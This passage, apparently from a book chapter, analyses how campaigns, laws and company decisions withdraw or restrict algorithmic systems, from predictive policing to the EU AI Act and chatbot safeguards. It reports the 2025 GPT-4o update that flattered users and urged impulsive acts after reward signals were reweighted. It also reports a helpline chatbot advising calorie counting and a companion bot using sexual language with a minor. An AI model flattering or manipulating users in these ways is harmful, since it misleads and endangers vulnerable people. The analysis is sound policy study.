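Johnson and colleagues studied what happens when people campaign against a system, using news reports, court documents and social media posts on 40 campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases, at least one owner had given up the system by early 2024. The researchers chose varied, well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if one city dropped it while others kept it, so the result should not be read as a success rate.

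They divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Campaigns can skip a phase or return to an earlier one. Events in Pittsburgh followed this order fairly closely.

In February 2017 the city, working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, began a trial of software that predicted where crime would occur, without telling the public. The trial became public in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. A group of students at the university then began to investigate by requesting public records, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing.

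The campaign reached a wide audience only in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. The students formed a coalition, held online teaching sessions and collected about 3,600 signatures on a petition. The city replied that the trial had ended and that it no longer used predictive policing. This left it free to start again, but that September the city council voted to ban the practice permanently. Johnson and colleagues use "death" for everything that happens afterwards, including what becomes of the technology and the people it affected.

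### What speeds or blocks a withdrawal

Pittsburgh's campaign took almost two years from discovery to decision, while the campaign against Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, took about a week. In May 2023 NPR reported that the association had dismissed its helpline staff after they voted to unionise, and intended to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight, advice that can trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted the accusation. Two days after her post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

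Johnson and colleagues identify several factors that help explain such differences. The people Tessa might harm were its users, so they knew it existed and could record what it told them. By contrast, residents of a neighbourhood may never learn that software is directing police to their street. Jordan's government has refused to reveal the full list of indicators it uses to decide which poor families receive cash. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, spent about a year and a half interviewing residents before publishing its findings in 2023. The government had stopped using the algorithm to set the amount of each payment but still used it to decide who was eligible.

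Tessa was also easy to switch off because little else depended on it. In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care disabled people received, and it cut many people's hours severely. When a court ruled against it, officials had to hurry to train human assessors, because the state still had to allocate care. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise owners to plan and budget for working without the algorithm before they start using it. An office with no such plan may keep a bad system because it has no other way to make decisions.

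Publicity can make a campaign much shorter. Oregon had spent four years on a tool for screening reports of child abuse when the Associated Press published an investigation into a similar tool in Allegheny County. A US senator contacted the state about racial bias, and within weeks Oregon decided to drop the tool. Lawsuits are slower and cost more. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets.

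Publicity may seem important partly because Johnson and colleagues needed enough public documents to reconstruct each campaign, and campaigns that succeeded through private conversations would have been hard to find. They also could not see the owners' internal discussions, so a company may have blamed public concern for dropping a product that was losing money anyway. The evidence about access and dependence is more convincing because it is clear how each would affect the outcome.

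### Systems that return

When a system is withdrawn, its earlier decisions often remain in place. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner did not review them. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not reconsider rejected applicants, and agencies did not reopen child welfare cases. Idaho was an exception and restored the original budgets of people whose care it had cut. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, and the vendor paid nothing. Hundreds of others in the same position as the plaintiffs received nothing.

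The product may also survive a customer's decision to stop using it. PredPol sold software that predicted where crime would happen, and Los Angeles police used it for about nine years. After they stopped, the company renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Public records showed contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and has kept versions of the predictive software.

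Other systems continue elsewhere, return later, or lose only one feature. Chappidi and Singh report that Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, dropped its analysis of their faces but kept the rest of the product. Many survey respondents also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for example when staff had more time.

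Reviving an abandoned system isn't always a failure. If a hospital withdrew a tool because it missed too many patients, and a better version finds them, the hospital has good reason to use it. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reviving a project. That record would help most when the original objection was to the purpose. If residents objected to police surveillance as such, a vendor should not be able to overcome their objection a few years later by offering a system with a lower error rate.

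### The cost of withdrawal and the replacement

Withdrawing a useful tool can also do harm. In the Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm that had the same information. Replacing the judges with the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people while keeping crime the same. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to return to court. Sunstein attributes the judges' errors to giving too much weight to the current charge, which made them too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offences and too harsh with low-risk people accused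 of serious ones.

If these estimates are right, a campaign that keeps such an algorithm out of court could leave thousands of people in jail unnecessarily. But the estimates are for an algorithm that makes the decisions itself. Real courts use scores as advice. Kentucky's judges soon went back to their old habits, and withdrawing a score that judges ignore would do very little harm.

Campaigns against AI systems do not always defend the people who are worst off. In New Zealand, a political party and some clinicians petitioned against an algorithm that adjusted waiting lists for surgery to make care more equal for Māori, Pasifika, rural and low-income patients. The petitioners called this racial discrimination. Whether or not they were right, abandoning the algorithm would have ended an attempt to reduce a disadvantage.

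The replacement is often a person or the procedure the system was meant to improve. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Johnson and colleagues name several replacements but don't compare their results with those of the abandoned systems, so their study of how campaigners win doesn't show how much better off people are afterwards.

Officials did examine the replacement in the case of school grades in England. The government cancelled the 2020 A-level exams, which decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated their students' grades, and an algorithm then adjusted the estimates, partly according to each school's past results, lowering about 39 per cent of them. Students protested, and within a week the authorities let each student keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

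In 2019, about a quarter of entries received one of the top two grades. The algorithm would have raised that to about 28 per cent, and the replacement grades raised it to 38 per cent. Ofqual, the exams regulator, later checked the results for different groups and found no evidence that either set of grades was systematically biased against disadvantaged students.

The new grades helped students who might have lost a university place because of how earlier pupils at their school had done. But they were much higher than those of previous years, which made them harder for universities and employers to compare. Nobody can say which set was more accurate, because the students never sat the exams. The case for the replacement therefore rests mainly on the objection to marking individuals down for their school's record, which a more accurate algorithm of the same kind would still have done.

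## Forbidding a purpose by law

An organisation that drops a system can bring it back later, and a rival can serve its customers in the meantime. A law can bind the organisation and its rivals at the same time. It also weakens the excuse that somebody else would build a worse version, since that version would be illegal too.

Supporters of bans argue that they are clear and hard to satisfy with paperwork, whereas a company that only has to assess a system's risks can write a poor assessment. Opponents reply that bans catch harmless uses, take away benefits, and push the harm towards people the law does not reach. Both sides can point to real cases, and much depends on how a ban is worded.

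### What a ban can forbid

Legislators can forbid a technique, a use, a class of user or an effect, and many laws combine these.

| What the law forbids | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A technique | City police may not use face recognition for any purpose | It covers harmless uses, while other techniques may do the same harm |
| A use | Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions | The software stays on sale for other uses, so inspectors must find out what buyers do with it |
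| A class of user | City departments may not use a tool, but shops and federal agents may | Someone outside the class can do the work |
| An effect | Nobody may use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Someone has to prove the harm |

In the invented benefits office, a ban on machine learning would not stop inspectors from scoring claims with a points formula on paper. A law against stopping payments because of a score would cover both methods and still let the office use scores to offer help.

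Legislators then have to decide which exceptions to allow and who enforces the ban. An exception can preserve a valuable use, but others can claim that their uses qualify too. A regulator that cannot inspect a system has to rely on complaints to find violations.

### The practices banned in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the best-known list of banned uses. Article 5 has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

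| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make harmful decisions | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | Same condition |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
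| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Using people's bodies or faces to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation | Police may still sort biometric data in some cases |
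| Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three kinds of search remain legal |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Legal with the person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Legitimate police work and safety testing, where national law allows them |

Few of these rules ban a technology. The rule on crime prediction, for example, is limited by the word "solely", so police may use a model to support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Sharma (2024) points out in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* that the Act also leaves out software that predicts where crime will happen and software that guesses gender identity.

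The ban on live face recognition has narrow exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law that permits these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

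Searching recorded footage is legal under looser rules, so the meaning of "live" matters. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition for minor offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march. Civil rights groups argued that the change broke the AI Act. Their case depended partly on whether police would identify marchers quickly enough for the search to count as live.

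Regulators have been slow to start. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices, which included the telemarketing industry. An older case shows that the ban on collecting faces may be hard to enforce abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database from images on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under data protection law. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and complained that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's behaviour.

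### The ban on AI-made sexual images

Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced thousands of nude images of real people, including children. The European Commission had not proposed a ban on AI nudification tools when it began revising the AI Act in November 2025. The member states and the European Parliament both added one in March, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that negotiators called it the "Grok amendment" and that Belgium's digital minister backed it. Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Digital Watch, *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*).

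The amendment treats suppliers and users differently. A supplier may not offer a system intended to make such images without consent. It also may not offer a general image generator that foreseeably makes them, unless the generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse requests. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the forbidden material, so someone who uses a poorly protected generator to draw a landscape does not violate the amendment.

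This is a ban on a purpose for a site that exists to undress people in photographs, but for a general image generator it is closer to a duty to install and maintain technical fixes. Legislators could hardly have avoided this, because the same model can produce a holiday poster and an abusive picture. Regulators will therefore have to judge how good a company's filters are, much as they would under a law on process.

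The drafters also tried to avoid making the ban too broad. It covers only realistic depictions, so it leaves out cartoons. It allows medical images, virtual fitting rooms that do not expose intimate parts, and simple retouching that does not make an existing picture more explicit.

Little enforcement was visible on the first day of the ban. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) puts the number at nine of the top ten, which together had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline.

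The researchers also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), eight of the ten sites removed clothing from the picture, and the only safeguard was a box the user ticked to claim consent. The woman did not exist, so these images harmed nobody, but the sites had no way to know that. The amendment's preamble calls for reliable evidence of consent from the person in the picture, which a tick from the user does not provide. A company can therefore also respond to a ban with a cosmetic change, but the wording of this amendment gives a regulator good grounds to reject such a change.

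One day is too short to judge the ban, but there are reasons to expect trouble enforcing it. Cuatrecasas explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large platforms. National regulators will therefore usually be responsible for small sites that run on another company's model. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Austria had not even named an authority, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

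The maximum penalty is also low for small companies. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives it as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the Act uses whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, and a regulator would have to find its owner and collect the fine.

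Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had warned of this in October in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of eight of the women were online at the time. Most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU, so Shultz and colleagues want the law to impose duties on the companies those sites depend on, such as app stores, payment providers and web hosts. The Commission has begun by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading.

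### Bans and duties for high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act regulates process. It classes certain uses as "high-risk", including many in hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits, and allows them on conditions. The supplier must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The supplier must then show that the system meets these requirements, though for most stand-alone systems it can assess this itself.

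Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of emotion recognition but not others. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions, but Article 5 does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger or impatience. Tracking customers counts as high-risk, so the call centre can use the same software on them once the supplier has met the Act's conditions for high-risk systems.

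The hypothetical benefits office would also be running a high-risk system. It could use the system once it had assessed the effect on claimants' fundamental rights, described its safeguards and notified a regulator. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, perhaps with an automated tool, to simplify this assessment. The template will save work for offices that do the assessment honestly, but it could also help a careless office produce a document that looks respectable.

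Unlike a ban, the duties can improve systems that do some good. For example, the amendment makes it easier to look for bias by letting more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when nothing else would work. The organisations must delete the data after correcting the bias.

But duties of this kind take longer to prepare than bans. They were due to apply from August 2026, and the amendment postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. The original bans needed no such standards and applied six months after the Act came into force, although the Commission still issued well over 100 pages of guidelines to explain them.

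The postponement also affects the distinction between live and recorded face recognition, because the Act's own requirement that police usually get authorisation to search recorded footage is one of the high-risk duties. That requirement won't apply until December 2027.

### City bans on police face recognition

American cities began banning face recognition five years before the AI Act. In May 2019 San Francisco forbade its departments, including the police, to obtain or use the technology or any information derived from it. Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis passed similar bans. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by barring private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Most of the other bans applied only to city government, so shops and federal agencies could keep using the technology.

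San Francisco's ban on facial recognition unintentionally covered many city employees' iPhones, which can unlock by recognising the owner's face. Within months the city amended the law so that staff could carry such phones if they left the feature off. The mistake was easy to correct, but it is typical of bans on a technique, which cover every product that contains it.

Police also found ways round the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. San Francisco's law already covered information obtained from face recognition, so stricter wording would probably not have prevented the requests. The city needed someone to check officers' requests to other forces.

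New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020, but in 2022, as violent crime rose, it let police use the technology to identify suspects in violent crimes. Politico found that police ran 15 searches over roughly the next ten months. Six produced matches, three of which were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The network's owner, a non-profit, linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests. The alerts went beyond the 2022 rules, which let police search for particular suspects but not continuously scan people in the street. The police paused the alerts.

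In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's specific approval. A year later it allowed them to use software that scored at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests, subject to limits on its use. The state had replaced a rule about purpose with one that depends partly on a parameter, the software's accuracy, which a manufacturer can raise to the required level.

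The bans' effect on policing is harder to determine. San Francisco's police had tested face recognition but were not using it when the ban passed, so comparing crime or arrests before and after would show very little. The few searches that officers requested from outside the department suggest that the ban kept routine use low, though the count would exclude any unrecorded searches.

Studies of cities that adopted face recognition offer indirect evidence about the effects of a ban, and their findings are mixed. In 2022, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that police use of the technology was associated with wider racial gaps in arrests. Their 2024 study of 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 linked its use to lower rates of homicide and other violent crime, with no wider racial gap in arrests for those offences. Cities that buy face recognition may also change their policing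 in other ways, so neither study shows what a ban would do, though the later one makes it harder to assume that a ban would do no harm.

### Two remedies for rent-setting software

Governments have recently tried both a ban and a redesign on the same product, software from the American company RealPage that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied private data on their leases and that the software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords normally hold rents down because tenants can go elsewhere. If they all take advice from software that has data on what each of them charges, they can raise rents with less fear that a competitor will undercut them, even without speaking to one another.

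In November 2025, the department announced a settlement that would let RealPage keep selling the software in a changed form. New York State had enacted a ban in October, and it took effect in December.

| | Justice Department settlement | New York State law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | RealPage | Software suppliers, and landlords who follow the recommendations |
| Competitors' current private data | RealPage may not use it to recommend rents or train models | Banned if the software uses it to recommend rents |
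| Competitors' private data at least 12 months old | RealPage may use it to train models | Banned on the same terms |
| Public data about competitors' rents | Allowed | No general exception |
| Design of the software | RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned users' prices | No specific requirements |
| Supervision | A monitor appointed by the court | Mainly the state attorney general |

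The settlement mostly restricts the data RealPage uses and how it designs its software. RealPage may not train models to detect price effects in areas smaller than a state, which should make it harder to coordinate rents within a neighbourhood. A monitor with access to the software can check whether RealPage complies, but a tenant could not. The weakness is that a model trained on year-old leases may still learn how far landlords can raise rents together. The age of the data does not rule this out, so it would have to be tested.

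New York forbids using an algorithm to recommend rents or other lease terms based on information collected from two or more landlords. A supplier cannot comply by using older data. A landlord may still use software that analyses only the landlord's own buildings, so even this law does not ban all rent-setting software.

RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech because it restricts advice based on public information. The company has a point that the law is broad, since a landlord can legally look up competitors' advertised rents and average them, but may break the law by following a program that does the same. The state's best answer is that a program used by thousands of landlords can affect a whole market in a way that one landlord with a spreadsheet cannot.

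The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through such software added about $25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced with it. They also found that landlords who used the software cut rents more readily in a downturn, and a complete ban might make those cuts less common. A good remedy would end the coordination and keep the quicker rent cuts, and the settlement is the more deliberate attempt to do both.

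There is little evidence yet of how either measure has affected rents. The effect will be hard to measure in New York because the state already limits rent increases for about a million apartments in New York City. The most useful comparison would be between unregulated buildings that had used the software and similar ones nearby that had not. If the ban worked, rents in the first group should have grown more slowly after December 2025. The federal settlement could be tested the same way in other states, and comparing the two results would show whether banning the function achieves more than limiting the data.

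### A ban on building superintelligence

The laws above restrict existing systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid a goal that AI companies are still pursuing. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

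Sanders has warned that people could lose control of superintelligent systems and that AI could eliminate tens of millions of American jobs. In early December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". If the sponsors are right about the danger, a ban has to come before anyone builds a superintelligence. The usual approach of correcting harm after it occurs would not work, because nobody could rely on a regulator to withdraw a system that had already escaped human control.

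Superintelligence is hard to define in law because nobody has built it. A ban on superintelligence alone might not apply until it was too late, so the bill also lists earlier warning signs. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that these definitions would make today's AI illegal. Supporters of a pause might accept that result, since the bill is meant to stop advanced development. But a legislator who wants to prevent a future danger and keep current products legal would have to vote against the bill or rewrite it.

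Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. AI already writes much of the leading companies' code and speeds up their research, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much of that work a person must do or approve. If the law required only approval, a company could comply by having an engineer sign off on changes that nobody had time to read.

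### Banning AI that cannot do what it claims

Sharma suggests a different target, "Impossible AI", meaning systems for tasks that no AI could perform. Common examples include software that is supposed to detect criminality or sexual orientation from a face. The argument is that criminality is not a trait a camera could measure, so better data cannot help. Fairness corrections cannot help either, because the results would still be meaningless even if the software were equally accurate for every group.

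This approach had some success in Europe. The first draft of the AI Act mainly required organisations to tell people when they were using emotion recognition. Campaigners objected that the technology relied on the discredited theory that everyone shows the same feelings through the same expressions. They also argued that regulating it risked making it respectable. The final Act banned it at work and in education, though not elsewhere. If software can't read emotions from expressions, that is as much a reason to ban it for customers as for employees, so the compromise makes more sense as protection for people who can't easily refuse.

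Sharma sees several obstacles to similar laws in the United States, including political resistance to regulating technology. The most serious is that people disagree about what is impossible. Many researchers expect better technology to solve the problems with emotion recognition. Predictive policing is even more disputed, and calling it impossible seems too strong, since police can forecast some patterns of recorded crime even if the records are biased.

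Critics can also weaken their own case by exaggerating what a product can do. Sharma, borrowing a term from Lee Vinsel, calls this "criti-hype". Senator Jeff Merkley, for example, worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents with great accuracy. That fear might lead to a ban on using the software at protests, but it would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works, and employers could keep using it to reject job applicants.

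Punishing false claims is more practical because it does not require proof that a task is impossible. Sharma recommended in 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, treat such products as deceptive. It has since done so in several cases. In November 2024 it acted against Evolv, which had claimed its AI scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Tests had found the detector barely better than chance on general writing, with an accuracy of 53 per cent.

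Such cases are easier to win than an argument about the nature of emotion, and they do not stop anyone from building a version that works. But the commission has no authority over police departments, which are among the most controversial buyers, although it can act against the companies that sell to them. A rule against false claims also doesn't cover harmful products that work as advertised. The objection to sites that undress people in photographs, for example, is that they work, and they work well enough to attract millions of visitors.

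## General-purpose models, whose uses are not fixed in advance

A language model that drafts letters, writes code and gives advice has no single purpose that a legislature could forbid, as it could with a site built only to make fake nude images from people's photographs. The model's developer also cannot know in advance what each customer will ask it to do. Arguments about purpose therefore turn to which uses the developer permits, when it releases a model, and how it makes money.

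Suppose the invented benefits office had never commissioned a scoring model and only bought a chatbot to draft letters. An inspector pastes in fifty claims and asks which ones look suspicious. The office is now scoring claims, but nobody chose a target or a threshold, and nobody wrote an impact assessment because there was never a project to assess. The chatbot's developer could train it to refuse such requests, but it might then also refuse to help a caseworker find claimants the office has underpaid.

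### Emotional reliance and the GPT-4o update

Some people become so attached to a chatbot that they neglect their friends, obligations or well-being. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Participants chose how long to chat, so this may be partly because unhappy people chat more.

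In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

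A change of weights can lead a model to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

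OpenAI's standard tests of the update before launch gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem.

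The rollout finished on a Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. These technical fixes worked quickly because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. They did not address any sycophancy already present in the older version, a risk OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time.

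OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. If OpenAI keeps that promise, testers like those who had doubts in April could stop a launch. But the company still considers users' ratings a useful training signal, so each new model will have to pass the sycophancy tests while learning partly from what people like to hear.

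### What OpenAI's safeguards changed

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, to encourage people who seemed too attached to ChatGPT to spend time with others. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* give three measures of the effect on conversations that suggest emotional reliance.

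| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in ordinary use that fell short of its guidelines | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Responses to more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored automatically | GPT-5 in August 2025 | Share meeting the guidelines rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| 507 responses to difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesirable responses |

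The automatic scores imply that failures fell by about 95 per cent, far more than the clinicians reported. The comparison with GPT-4o should have favoured the new model even more, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the August version was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations. But OpenAI used its guidelines both to train the model and to score it, so the automatic test may partly measure how well the model learned the guidelines. Clinicians also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.

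OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare, so even an accurate detector may flag more people wrongly than correctly, as the model in the hypothetical benefits office did.

All these figures measure what the model wrote, not whether anyone became less dependent on it. Reliance also builds up over time, and OpenAI said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. In October it reported over 95 per cent reliability in difficult long conversations, but only for self-harm and suicide. It later gave its models short safety summaries to help them detect risks that become clear only gradually, but these cover only self-harm and harm to others.

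### Character.AI's limit for teenagers

Character.AI runs an app where people chat with characters that other users have created. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took effect on 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. The ban affected about 10 per cent of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

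The company said it was responding partly to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the chat itself is harmful, a better filter will not remove the harm. The company was also under pressure from regulators and lawsuits, including one filed in 2024 over a child's suicide, so its statement is weak evidence that it would have made the change without that pressure.

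The change went deeper than OpenAI's adjustments because it affected who could use the product and for what. It is unclear whether it helped. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported immediate questions about how the company would check ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, reports that it was easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people were still getting access.

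Losing access to a chatbot can also hurt its users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses online accounts of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. Some users had come to depend on the chats to get through difficult times, and wanted time to adjust and a replacement. Many of these users still supported limits on sexual material. One described a chatbot that continued using sexual language after the user said they were underage, which shows why a platform might not want to rely on filters alone.

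No one appears to have published a measurement of the ban's effect on teenagers' well-being. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over it, as the Wisconsin study compared students on either side of a cut-off. They would also have to ask about other chatbots, because a teenager who leaves one app may open another. One large alternative became less available in January 2026, when Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reports that Meta was planning a version for teenagers limited to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. That would give a general system a narrower purpose, which outsiders could judge more easily.

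Character.AI's limit may not last. By October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. They were concerned that the restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). Ending the chats also did not affect the records the company already held. The states opposed a plan to sell users' chat histories, which officials said included explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*).

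### Instructions and usage policies

Developers of general-purpose models limit how people use them in two main ways. They set a usage policy, which is part of the customer agreement and lists forbidden uses, and they give the model system-level instructions on how to behave. Developers can enforce the policy by closing a customer's account, but the instructions work only if the model follows them.

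Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance*, describe who can set and change these instructions.

| Who | What they can set | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Baseline rules, including bans on certain content | Nobody further down |
| A business that builds a product on the model | Instructions for its own product, within those rules | The developer |
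| The user | Requests and lasting preferences, such as a style of writing | The developer and the business |

Most developers keep their system prompts secret, so a business may not know every rule that affects its product. Developers can also rewrite these prompts quickly, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night in April. A rule that protects people could therefore disappear without outsiders noticing.

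To find out how well such instructions work, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers. Some found that instructions naming particular values reduced unsafe responses, or let a business adjust a model without retraining it. Others found that models remained unsafe for some uses despite explicit instructions, or followed values from their training more reliably than values a user had specified. Small differences in wording, such as "must" instead of "should", can also matter. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulating the text of the instructions could give governments a "false sense of control", because it does not guarantee how the model will behave. An American executive order and a European code of practice already treat system prompts as something to govern.

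The supplier of the benefits office's chatbot could forbid customers to use it to judge who might be committing fraud, but the inspector might never read that policy. The inspector would be more likely to notice if the chatbot were instructed to refuse such requests, but might get round the refusal by rewording the question. The office's manager could do more by telling staff that no claimant may lose money because of a chatbot's answer, and by checking the reasons staff record for each investigation.

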